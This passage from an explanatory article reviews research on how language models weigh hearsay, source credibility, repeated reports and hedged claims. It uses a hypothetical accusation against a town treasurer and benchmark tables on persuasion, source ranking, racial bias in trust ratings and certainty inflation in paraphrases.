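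Nguyen and Salim also studied the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. They used another language model to classify 9,000 passages of this reasoning, after comparing its labels with their own on a smaller sample. In about 43% of the passages, the models checked whether the statement was true. When the statement was false, models that did this answered correctly only 25% of the time, compared with 76% when they did not. This correlation could arise because some prompts encourage both fact-checking and errors, so Nguyen and Salim tested the models again with instructions on whether to check facts. The table shows the average accuracy of the ten models on false statements.

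| Expression | No instruction | Told to check facts | Told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

Adding one sentence that told the models not to check facts recovered much of the lost accuracy, which suggests that they can recognise a stated belief but often judge whether it is true instead. The clearest example is the largest Qwen model, which acknowledged 33% of false beliefs stated with "believe" before the instruction was added and 96% afterwards. Size alone doesn't explain which models fail, since the largest Llama and Gemma models acknowledged 93% and 97% without the instruction.

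Nguyen and Salim then examined the models' attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. In nine of the ten models, attention to the statement was significantly higher when the model wrongly denied that someone held a false belief. In one model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, reducing that attention while it wrote its answer raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%. Its accuracy at judging whether the same statements were true fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models gained little or nothing, and one of them got worse.

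Telling an assistant never to check facts would make it better at acknowledging users' beliefs but worse at correcting falsehoods, and most users want both. A good reply to a false belief can acknowledge that the user holds it and then explain why it is wrong. Nguyen and Salim's multiple-choice format did not allow that answer. They also tested no proprietary models and no conversations longer than one turn.

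These tests measure attribution, which is different from weighing evidence. A model could answer every KaBLE question correctly by repeating the user's belief back, yet treat that belief as proof when asked what happened to the money. It could also wrongly deny that the user believes the treasurer is guilty while still giving the user's suspicion the right weight. Attribution still matters for weighing, because a model that loses track of who made a claim cannot assess that person's basis for it.

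Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, who distinguish evidence from commitment, used short controlled stories to test whether models choose expressions such as "may" and "must" to match the evidence. The models' performance was limited and not robust. A model may therefore identify the investigator's evidence as incomplete and still use a word that is too strong for it.

### How much "someone said" reduces a change in belief

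Jhang tested more directly how models weigh claims, by presenting the same sentence once as something the model had learned and once as something a stranger had said. Each item starts with a short description of a scene, taken from a photo caption, and a statement that might be true of it. People had added two sentences to each item, one that makes the statement more likely and one that makes it less likely. In Jhang's example, wet ground and passers-by holding umbrellas suggest that it has rained, while news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely.

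The model first reads only the scene and gives the probability that the statement is true. In a new conversation, it reads the scene again with one of the extra sentences, after the words "Here is something else you learned". In another, the same sentence follows "Someone said that". Jhang then calculates how far the probability moved in the direction that the sentence should push it, and averages the result for the two sentences:

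movement = (probability after the strengthening sentence − probability after the weakening sentence) / 2

The starting probability cancels out of this average. If a model gives 80% after the strengthening sentence and 40% after the weakening one, its average movement is 20 points.

The main tests covered 15 set-ups using 13 models. When the models had "learned" the extra sentence, the average movement was between 16 and 29 points. The reported wording reduced this movement by 2 to 9 points, or 11% to 37%, in 13 set-ups. Jhang could not establish any reduction in the other two, which used gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen model. Before the main tests, Jhang had set 5 points as the smallest difference of interest. The reduction reached that figure in six set-ups, but only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite clearly exceeded it after allowing for sampling error.

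For seven of the set-ups, Jhang also gives separate results for strengthening and weakening sentences. The first two columns of figures show the average change in probability, in points. The last column shows how often a probability moved in the wrong direction. Each cell gives the figure for "learned" first, then the figure for "someone said".

| Model | Strengthening sentence | Weakening sentence | Wrong-direction moves |
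|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +15.9, +15.0 | −21.3, −18.3 | 14.6%, 17.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | +14.4, +4.7 | −25.6, −25.7 | 16.3%, 22.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +25.9, +23.3 | −24.7, −16.5 | 9.2%, 11.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | +17.8, +16.1 | −17.3, −17.2 | 16.3%, 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +25.4, +24.0 | −18.6, −13.9 | 7.9%, 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | +26.9, +25.5 | −26.4, −19.6 | 6.2%, 9.2% |
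| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | +27.9, +24.9 | −28.7, −23.5 | 5.0%, 7.9% |

Some models discounted strengthening and weakening sentences by very different amounts. OLMo-2 lost two thirds of its response to strengthening sentences and none of its response to weakening ones. GPT-6.1 Sol discounted weakening sentences more, losing a third of its response to them and a tenth of its response to strengthening ones.

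In a dispute, this pattern could make the wording of a question affect which side's hearsay counts for more. Suppose GPT-6.1 Sol treated rumours about the treasurer in the same way, and the user asked how likely it was that she took the money. A rumour that she had a secret bank account would keep most of its force, while a rumour that somebody else knew her password would lose a third of it. If the user instead asked how likely it was that she was innocent, the reverse would happen. Jhang noticed the pattern only after seeing the results and did not test it formally, so it may not hold up.

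Moves in the wrong direction became more common in all seven set-ups, by 2.5 to 5.8 percentage points. Jhang takes this to mean that reporting changes the direction of movement as well as its size. Ordinary discounting should change only the size. If a sentence makes a statement more likely, an unreliable report of that sentence should still make the statement slightly more likely, unless the speaker is wrong more often than chance or has shown some doubt.

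People sometimes say "someone said that" to distance themselves from a claim, and Jhang suggests that models may have picked up on the doubt this implies. Alternatively, the phrase may shift the model's focus toward why somebody would make the claim and away from whether it is true.

Random variation could also explain part of the increase. The models gave their probabilities in separate conversations. When Jhang repeated some prompts, the two answers differed by an average of about 8 to 10 points in the two smallest of the seven models and 2 points in GPT-6.1 Sol. If the reported wording brings the average movement closer to zero, the same random variation will push more answers past zero in the wrong direction. The increase doesn't rule out simple discounting, and Jhang doesn't claim it does.

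Some discounts were also much larger than the averages suggest. One scene showed a child with a backpack, and the weakening sentence said that the child was running away from home. Five models put the original statement at 0–5% after "learning" this, but at 60–85% when someone had only said it. They seem to have treated the report as far-fetched, which is often sensible when an anonymous speaker makes a surprising claim.

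One Gemma model may have discounted a reported claim too heavily. The scene showed college football players in a game, and the weakening sentence was that the players were all ten years old. The model lowered its probability for the statement from 80% to 0% when it had "learned" this, but raised it to 100% when someone had said it. Rejecting the report would justify going back to 80%. Going higher would require a reason to think that a false remark about the players' ages makes the statement more likely.

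The average discount in Gemini 3.8 Flash, the one model that Jhang ran at two levels of reasoning effort, was 4.1 points at both levels.

Jhang also looked at whether models were less sure of their own estimates after a report than after a learned fact. In part of the experiment, models gave five possible probabilities with a weight for each. In the five set-ups that reached the models through coding-agent software, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the five estimates drew closer together after a learned fact. They were 6% to 11% more spread out after a report than after the same fact. A reader who tracked the weight of evidence would show the same pattern, since a rumour leaves more to find out. But the differences were less than two points, Jhang examined them only after seeing the main results, and the two small models run locally did not show the pattern.

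### Whether the discount is large enough

Jhang had no human answers to compare the discount with, but probability theory can show how much trust the models' behaviour implies. Let H be the statement, U the extra sentence and r the probability that U is true once someone has said it. If the report matters only because of what it shows about U, then:

P(H | report) = r × P(H | U) + (1 − r) × P(H | not U)

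Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the treasurer is guilty. Learning that she had a secret bank account would raise this to 60%, and learning that she didn't would lower it to 8%. The reader then hears a rumour that she has one, and gives it a 20% chance of being true. The probability of guilt should rise to 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 8%, or 18.4%. This rise of 8.4 points is about 17% of the 50-point rise that proof of the account would justify.

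The share of the movement that survives cannot exceed r. If U makes H more likely, then the absence of U makes H less likely, so the second term can only lower the result. A coherent reader must therefore think the reported sentence is at least as likely as the surviving share. Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept 86% of its average movement. A reader who did the same with the rumour about the bank account would raise the probability of guilt to 53%, and would have to think the rumour at least 86% likely to be true.

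In the 13 set-ups with a confirmed discount, the surviving share ranged from 63% to 89%. Those figures may be quite reasonable for remarks about everyday photographs, because a stranger who says there is a festival nearby is usually right and has little reason to lie. The same figures would be far too high for an anonymous accusation of theft, because accusers may have grudges and the claim is much less common.

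Models do not update coherently, so r in this calculation may not correspond to anything they represent. The calculation also assumes that the model is certain of the sentence it "learned". If the model doubts that sentence, the true minimum is lower.

The larger uncertainty is whether models would trust an accuser less than they trust a stranger describing a street. Jhang's results cannot settle this, because he used a single phrase for reported speech, never named the speaker and took all the scenes from short captions. He is the preprint's only author, and he checked the direction of just 20 of the extra sentences himself, agreeing with the dataset's label on 17. His conclusion that models change their judgments less when a claim is only reported is fairly secure, since it held across several families of models. Any estimate of how much they discount allegations is a guess until someone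 tests it.

### Which wordings persuade a model

A model may also respond to features of a sentence that have nothing to do with evidence. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, built a benchmark called EoBench to compare 19 ways of expressing a belief. They started from 3,462 well-defined facts, replaced the correct answer in each with a wrong one, and expressed every resulting falsehood in all 19 ways. This produced 65,778 expressions, such as these versions of the claim that London is the capital of France:

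| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | "The capital of France is London." |
| Hearsay | "I've heard that London is the capital of France." |
| Belief report | "My brother believes the capital of France is London." |
| Weak commitment | "The capital of France might be London." |
| Appeal to authority | "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London." |
| Command | "Remember that London is the capital of France." |
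| Child-directed | "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London." |

After each expression, the researchers asked the model whether the true fact was correct and whether the false one was. They counted the model as persuaded only if it rejected the true fact and accepted the false one. They tested 18 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters.

Belief reports and statements of weak commitment were among the least persuasive wordings, as they should be. Counterfactual sentences, which place the false claim in an imagined situation, were also unpersuasive. The most persuasive wordings included formal language, commands, the tone people use with small children, and appeals to authority, which can be good evidence if the source exists and makes the claim.

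Tone and commands deserve almost no weight. "Remember that the treasurer took the money" contains no more information than "The treasurer took the money", and neither gives a source. "My brother believes that she took it" at least identifies someone the user could question. A model that accepts the claim more readily when it is phrased as a command than when it is attributed to the brother discounts it for his uncertainty but not for the command's lack of a source.

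Du and colleagues found that larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, were generally less likely to accept the false claim. Every claim in EoBench is false, so this resistance is welcome there, but it could be a fault elsewhere. If an audit published after training shows that the treasurer's records were in order, a model that sticks to what it learned earlier will give an outdated answer. With only false claims, EoBench cannot show whether the models that resist falsehoods also resist good evidence.

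The results also do not measure how much a model's probability changed. A wording that persuades more often may only change a few borderline answers from "no" to "yes". Jhang's experiment does measure the change, but in scenes where the model has no stored fact that contradicts the claim. The treasurer case is closer to Jhang's scenes in this respect, since no model has reliable information about who took the money.

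In an earlier study, from 2023, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto added phrases such as "I've heard it's" and "I'm sure" to questions, and found that models' accuracy varied by up to 80% between phrases. Phrases expressing great certainty made the answers less accurate. The models in that study are now several generations old, so its figures are of historical interest only. But Nguyen and Salim found that much newer models also became less accurate when a user claimed to be 100% confident of a falsehood.

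### Whether models tell proof from speculation

Current models do not distinguish proof from speculation reliably enough for users to rely on them in a dispute. They usually recognise when a claim is attributed to someone, and most give a reported claim somewhat less weight than an established one. But the average discount is modest, it can apply mainly to claims on one side of a question, and some models treat a confident tone as evidence. The word "alleges" in the news site's article may therefore lower a model's estimate of the treasurer's guilt by much less than the user assumes.

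A user could check whether a model discounts the colleague's claim by first asking how likely it is to be true, given that the colleague has not said how he knows, and only then asking what it would imply about the missing money if it were true. If the model's first answer puts an unexplained accusation at 90%, the user can see the mistake. None of these studies tested whether questioning models this way also makes their answers more accurate.

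## How models judge sources and repeated claims

The probability that the colleague's accusation is true depends partly on what kind of source he is. A careful reader would ask whether he was in a position to know, how often he has been right before, what he stands to gain, and whether anyone who agrees with him found out independently.

### What should count in a source

Access to the facts comes first, because a source without it can only repeat what other people say. The colleague's honesty hardly matters if he left the town hall a year before the money disappeared. But if he saw the payment orders on the treasurer's screen, he has something to report even if he dislikes her.

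A source's track record helps most when it covers the same kind of claim as the one being judged. A local news site may report council meetings accurately every week, but that shows little about whether its reporters can tell theft from bad bookkeeping.

Motive matters to the extent that it changes how likely someone would be to make the claim if it were false. The earlier calculation assumed a 5% chance that the colleague would accuse an innocent treasurer. If a reader learns that the treasurer had him dismissed and raises that figure to 20%, the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 2, and the probability of her guilt falls from 47% to 18%. His grudge would matter much less if he enclosed copies of the payment orders, because anyone could check them with the bank. Motive can also strengthen a claim. If a deputy says he signed blank payment forms for her, his statement is more credible because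 few people invent stories that get them into trouble.

Judging whether sources are independent requires looking at how they relate to each other. The news site that repeats the colleague's claim adds no evidence unless the site checked it. The investigator's independence is harder to judge. He read the bank records himself, but if he had already read the accusation, it may have influenced which payments he found suspicious.

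### How a claim can seem to confirm itself

Circular reporting can make a claim with no basis look well supported. In 2014 the journalist Eric Randall described a harmless example in *The New Yorker*. In July 2008 a student named Dylan Breves edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark". Breves had made the name up as a joke and gave no source, but nobody removed it. Over the next few years the *Independent*, the *Daily Mail* and a book from a university press all used the name. The *Telegraph* used it in 2010, and Wikipedia's article then cited the *Telegraph* as evidence for it.

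A reader who checked the claim after that would have found that it cited a national newspaper and that other publications agreed. The dates showed that the sourcing was circular, since the article Wikipedia cited was published two years after the claim it supported. A nickname can become genuine if enough people use it, but repeating an accusation against a treasurer does not make it true.

Ordinary copying is very common in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 for text that closely matched another outlet's, and found a match for 18.9%. This is a low estimate because the sample left out most of the collection it came from. Of 150 matching pairs, 52 shared a news agency's story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 shared other licensed material and 8 reproduced the same press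 release. Nearly all the rest were software errors. Readers may recognise an agency story by its credit line, but are less likely to know that two newspapers have the same owner.

### Which sources models believe

An early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), tested how models respond to a text's content without information about its source. The researchers gave models of the time, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, two web passages with opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The passages came without web addresses or publication dates. Models chose a passage's answer substantially more often if the passage began with a line saying that it was about the question. Scientific references and confident wording had little effect or made a passage slightly less persuasive.

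Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of the source itself. They created 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions of fictional people, buildings, organisations and other things by changing one detail at a time, such as a person's profession. No model could have learned the right answer in training, and both versions were equally plausible. They presented each pair as two plain tables so that neither version benefited from better prose.

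They then attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, social media users and private individuals. The agencies and newspapers were named after imaginary towns, as in "Civil Registry of [town]" and "The [town] Herald". The social media users had handles such as @GrantedMortal7505, and the private individuals had common American names. The researchers asked 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families to choose between the two versions, and presented each pair in both orders because models often favour one position.

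Their measure is the change in the model's probability for an answer when the sources appear:

preference = P(answer A | tables with sources) − P(answer A | tables without sources)

If a model gives answer A a 50% probability without sources, and 70% when A comes from a registry and B from a social media user, its preference for the registry is 20 percentage points.

All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Their combined ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual. Every model also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects. The ranking mostly held when the models could reply that the question had no answer. That would often have been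 the best reply, because the two tables were equally plausible, but twelve models gave it less than half of the probability.

This ranking makes sense for a date of birth, which a civil registry has good access to, but much less sense when the institution is a party to the dispute. For example, a town hall commenting on its own missing money is a government source, but it has a strong motive to protect itself. Schuster and colleagues do not recommend the ranking, and they point out that special interests can capture institutions.

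A model's stated opinion of a source also doesn't always match how much it relies on that source. When the researchers asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answers agreed with the models' behaviour in 139 of 195 comparisons and significantly contradicted it in 38.

Models are much worse at telling a good news site from a bad one. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news site had given a figure and asked again. The figure was sometimes right and sometimes too large or too small by a factor of two or three. The 132 sites were real, and their popularity and reliability varied separately. The reliability scores came from a composite of existing ratings.

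A model should change its answer more when a claim comes from a more reliable site. In the study, the size of the change had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where 0 is no match and 1 is a perfect one. The correlation with popularity was about twice as large, but both were weak. Given two sites that differed in reliability, even the best models changed their answers more for the more reliable one only 52% of the time, when chance is 50%. Larger and newer models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing sources. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, from 2025.

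Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to rate each site's reliability before answering, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published ones. The models' changes then correlated fairly well with their own ratings (0.46), but only slightly better than before with real reliability (0.09). An instruction to rate the source first is easy to add and worth including, but it does not solve the problem.

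The two studies are consistent if models respond to broad labels and not to the records of particular publications. Jhang cites an experiment by Bajaj and Tiganj that fits that explanation, in which models deferred more readily to an answer labelled as a human expert's. The two studies also differed in design. One used invented facts and two competing sources, while the other used real facts and one source at a time.

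### How repetition overrides the source

Schuster and colleagues next paired one government table with a conflicting version from social media. They either repeated the social media version or attributed it to two users. The table below shows how much each arrangement changed the models' answers, on average, compared with presenting each version once.

| Support for the social media version | Average shift | Version the models then favoured |
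|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points | Government |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |

Showing a model one user's table twice had almost as much effect as showing it tables from two users. Naming a second user above a single table had little effect. So the repeated text caused most of the shift, and the number of people behind it caused very little. A careful reader would give weight to the second person but not to the second copy. People make a similar mistake, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, when they rate a statement as more accurate because they have seen it before.

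The researchers then told the models to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility, and not let "simple repetition of information" influence their choice. These instructions helped, especially when one user's table appeared twice, but in most cases did not restore the original ranking.

Training worked better. The goal was for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer a prompt with a repeated table as the original model had answered it without the repetition. The training examples used newspapers and private individuals, and the test used government agencies and social media users. Together with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 in conflicts between government agencies and social media users. When the government table competed with an unattributed one, the effect fell from 45.9 points to about 9.6, and the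 model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government.

The improvement is large, but it was measured in one small model that had to choose an answer without reasoning in writing. Deleting the duplicate tables would also have worked in such a simple test. The training also preserves the model's original ranking of sources, so a model that gives town halls too much weight will continue to do so.

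The effect also appears with news reports. Metales and colleagues showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented outlets. The models accepted the following shares:

| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies with a note that all are one wire story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 0% | 74% |
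| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 62% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, because the reports were their only evidence. The two small models treated copies from different outlets as confirmation, and the note about the copies' common origin made no significant difference. Acceptance by the two Gemini models rose from one report to three copies, but the increases were not statistically significant, and Flash already accepted almost every claim after one report.

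Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overcorrected. Three copies of one story should count as one report, and the model had accepted 64% of the claims when one report supported them. With the note, it accepted none and called 90% of them false. When it could also answer "unsure", it chose that for every claim with the note, which is much easier to defend.

Telling a model to count each source only once can also make it discard good evidence. Suppose two clerks separately read the same bank statement and both report a payment to the treasurer's account. If somebody falsified the statement, both clerks are wrong, but they are unlikely to have both misread it in the same way. The second clerk's report is therefore stronger evidence than a copy of the first report, but weaker than a report from an independent source.

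Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, used an artificial game to calculate how much weight agreeing reports from one source should get. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the researchers varied how strongly errors in one source's reports were correlated. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth 3 independent reports at a correlation of 0, 1.7 at 0.3, 1.3 at 0.6 and 1 at 1. Counting each source once is exactly right only when the correlation is 1.

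In all 744 games with independent reports (a correlation of 0), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol obeyed the instruction to count each source once. Their answers were almost perfect without the instruction, but with it they missed the correct probability by about 21 percentage points (root-mean-square error). The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies. The prompt told the models how strongly the reports depended on each other, which a reader of real news seldom knows.

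### Credibility and wording in Turkish

Turkish verb endings can partly show how much a speaker trusts a source. Speakers describing a past event often choose between *-DI*, which grammarians associate with events the speaker witnessed or firmly vouches for, and *-mIş*, which they associate with hearsay and inference. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to finish sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water…" and "According to the lady next door, the water…". Both sentences report secondhand information, so only the source's credibility differs. When speakers used one of the two endings, they chose *-DI* 68% of the time after trustworthy sources and 52% of the time after untrustworthy ones.

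Ten language models, most of them small and adapted for Turkish, showed no such stable pattern across three versions of the task. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model came closest. When the instructions asked for the past tense, it used *-DI* 98% of the time after trustworthy sources and 84% after untrustworthy ones. The Orbita model used *-DI* more after untrustworthy sources when it completed the sentences freely, but less in the other two versions. When the models had to choose between two given words, none showed a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

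Several models rarely produced a usable ending, so some of these failures reflect trouble with Turkish grammar or with following instructions more than poor judgment of credibility. The study also measures how models word a claim, not whether they believe it. Even so, a model translating the colleague's accusation into Turkish may have to pick an ending, and picking *-DI* by default can make it sound as if someone saw the theft.

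### Sources described by race

A model can also discount a source for reasons unrelated to access, record, motive or independence. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* tested this with its urn game, in which a reporter tells the model the colour of a chip. The reports were true 80% of the time, but the model didn't know this and had to estimate the reporter's reliability. A reliability of 0.5 would make a report worthless. The researchers changed only the description of the reporter, for instance from "a white male professor" to "a Black male professor".

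The table gives the share of reporters whom five of the ten set-ups rated at exactly 0.5, and the average rating for the rest.

| Model | Black-described: rated 0.5 | White-described: rated 0.5 | Average rating for the rest (Black, white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 46% | 9% | 0.85, 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 35% | 47% | 0.99, 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93, 0.93 |
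| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39% | 29% | 0.78, 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0% | 0% | 0.91, 0.86 |

Luna rated Black-described reporters as slightly more reliable than white-described reporters when it assessed them, but it set their reports aside five times as often. Averaged over all sessions, it gave Black-described reporters a reliability of 0.69, against 0.78 for white-described reporters. A check limited to the reporters it assessed would miss this problem and find a small bias in favor of Black-described reporters. Among the other models, Terra set aside white-described reporters more often, Opus 5 never set anyone aside, and the differences for Haiku and Sonnet were not significant.

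Luna often justified a rating of 0.5 by stating that it had not used the reporter's race. Race gives no information about whether a witness saw the chip, so Luna was right to ignore the description, but it should still have counted the report. Simple instructions made it set aside more reports. At low effort, Luna set aside 34% of reports from people described as Black and 13% from people described as white. When warned that reports were not always accurate, it set aside 72% and 37%. When told to treat the description as irrelevant, it set aside 63% to 93% of reports in every group.

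The gap almost disappeared when the game ran for twelve rounds and the model learned after each one whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the difference in trust was below 0.02 in at least four of the five set-ups. Real disputes rarely provide such quick feedback. The game is also artificial and has no human results for comparison, so it can't show how often models ignore real witnesses or whether people would do better.

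### What to check when the origin is unknown

A model that finds five reports about the treasurer can seldom trace each one to the person who first made the claim. Publication dates show which report came first and whether a supposed confirmation appeared after the claim it supports. Shared quotations, mistakes and omissions suggest a common origin. A new witness or document, if real, suggests that somebody investigated independently.

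Software can do some of this comparison. The text-matching program that Metales and colleagues used linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the versions that a language model had reworded. A second test measured how many of the people, places and organisations in a later report were missing from the earlier one. It separated reworded copies from independent reports almost perfectly, but recognised only 17% of ordinary news articles that drew on the same source. Finding no sign of copying is therefore weak evidence that two reports are independent.

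Showing the model only one report from each group of suspected copies still greatly reduced how many false claims it accepted. In a simulation that inserted claims into real news articles, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false ones without this filtering. With filtering, it accepted 9% when the repeats were plain copies, 14% when they were reworded, and 34% when the rewording added invented details. Its acceptance of true claims also fell by 2.4 percentage points. Comparing texts cannot expose people who agree on a false story in advance and then write it up separately.

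If the origin remains unknown, the model can calculate the probability twice, once assuming the reports share a source and once assuming they don't. For two accusations against the treasurer, this gives the 47% and 88% calculated earlier, neither of which is high enough to call her a thief. The model should also look for any report that explains how its source knows. If none does, finding another report that also lacks an explanation will not help much.

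## How hedges disappear in summaries, rewriting and stored notes

A model can weigh a source only if the text it reads still shows who made the claim and how sure they were. Summaries, rewrites and stored notes often lose that information. This causes certainty inflation, where a claim sounds more certain than it did in the original although nobody has found new evidence.

### Three rewrites of one sentence

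Suppose the town sues the treasurer, and three writers, human or machine, each shorten the previous writer's sentence about the complaint:

| Version | Sentence | Words of doubt lost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "The complaint alleges that she may have moved town funds." | None |
| First rewrite | "The complaint alleges that she moved town funds." | "may have" |
| Second rewrite | "She reportedly moved town funds." | "The complaint alleges" |
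| Third rewrite | "She moved town funds." | "reportedly" |

The first rewrite already misreports the complaint, which only raised a possibility, but it still mentions the complaint, so a reader can look it up and restore "may have." The second does more lasting damage because "reportedly" leaves the reader without a source to check. The third removes the last sign of doubt.

An editor who looked only for invented facts would approve all three, because the treasurer, the money and the transfer all appear in the original. The last sentence might be true. Moving money between accounts is part of a treasurer's job, so a fourth writer who changed "moved" to "took" would add an accusation of theft. A rewrite can also attribute a claim to a more authoritative source. Grybniak alleges that Google's and X's systems did this by attributing the SEC's accusation to a court.

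### How often models change the certainty of a text

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often this happens when a model rewrites a text and is supposed to preserve its meaning. They call a meaningful change in expressed certainty "certainty distortion". If c is the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change is:

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

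The distortion rate is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero, so it counts falls in certainty as well as rises.

Existing software for scoring the certainty of a single text missed subtle changes, so Belem and colleagues compared texts in pairs. They showed GPT-5.4 mini the original and the rewrite, labeled "Text A" and "Text B", and asked it to rate on a five-point scale which one expressed the main finding with more certainty. They then repeated the question with the order reversed, and counted the pair as a tie if the model picked a different text each time.

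As a check on this judge, 129 people compared 240 pairs of sentences between them. They agreed with each other only weakly, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical person's. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human reader, but its rates are approximate because readers often disagree about which of two sentences sounds surer. In those rates, a slight change of tone also counts as much as the loss of "may".

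The main test used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The table shows the share of rewrites whose certainty changed.

| Model | Science: paraphrase | Science: rewritten as news | X-rays: paraphrase | X-rays: simplified for a patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
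| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The exceptions were GPT-5.4 nano and Llama on the science sentences, which raised and lowered it about equally often, and Llama on the X-ray reports, which lowered it more often. In one case, a radiologist had listed chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone, and Qwen3's paraphrase gave the disease as the cause.

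Models raise the certainty of hedged sentences much more often than these averages suggest. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano did so for 50% to 75% of the least certain science sentences. For X-ray reports the figure was 25% to 30%. An allegation starts out uncertain, so these rates are more relevant to the treasurer's case.

The lower rates for X-rays may reflect what models learned in training. A model has already seen many sentences that resemble a scientific finding, often stated more confidently, but few that resemble a report on one patient. The treasurer case is more like the X-rays in this respect. This explanation is unproven, and Belem and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a model's agreement with a scientific claim and whether it made the claim sound more or less certain.

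Larger models also changed certainty, but not always upwards. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of them and raised it in 32%. GPT-5.4 changed 46% but raised only 15%, so it lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it. Lowering certainty is also an error. If "the audit found eleven payments without invoices" becomes "the audit suggested that some invoices may be missing", the user loses the best evidence in the case.

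When models worked on whole abstracts instead of single sentences, they changed a smaller share of the claims, 15% to 25%, but raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues have not yet checked this version of their judge against human readers.

### Repeated paraphrase and the limits of instructions

The researchers imitated a chain of rewrites by having each model paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions. Most of the change in the scientific findings came in the first paraphrase, but certainty in the X-ray reports kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain hardly changed.

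The share of inflated sentences grew more slowly than it would have if the errors were independent. If each paraphrase had inflated a fifth of the sentences still intact, 67% would have been inflated after five paraphrases. Some sentences may be less prone to inflation than others, or later paraphrases may sometimes undo it.

X-ray reports contain about 4.8 expressions of doubt or sourcing per 100 words, compared with 1.5 in the science sentences, so repeated paraphrasing can remove more of them. Complaints and investigators' letters are also full of such expressions and might lose them in the same way, but Belem and colleagues did not test these documents.

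The researchers told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and leave the level of certainty unchanged, which helped only partly. With all three instructions, the average distortion rate on the science sentences fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instruction about certainty also removed most of the upward bias, so rises and falls in certainty became about equally common. That improves the average, but overly cautious summaries for some users don't help those who read inflated ones.

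### Human and machine summaries of science

Human writers inflate claims too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that the media inflate around 30% of scientific findings. Their own judge detected a change in certainty, in either direction, in 23.9% of human-written news sentences about the findings in their test. The models' rates on the same task were 44% to 75%. The comparison is rough because journalists may have had other information and nobody had asked them to preserve the original certainty.

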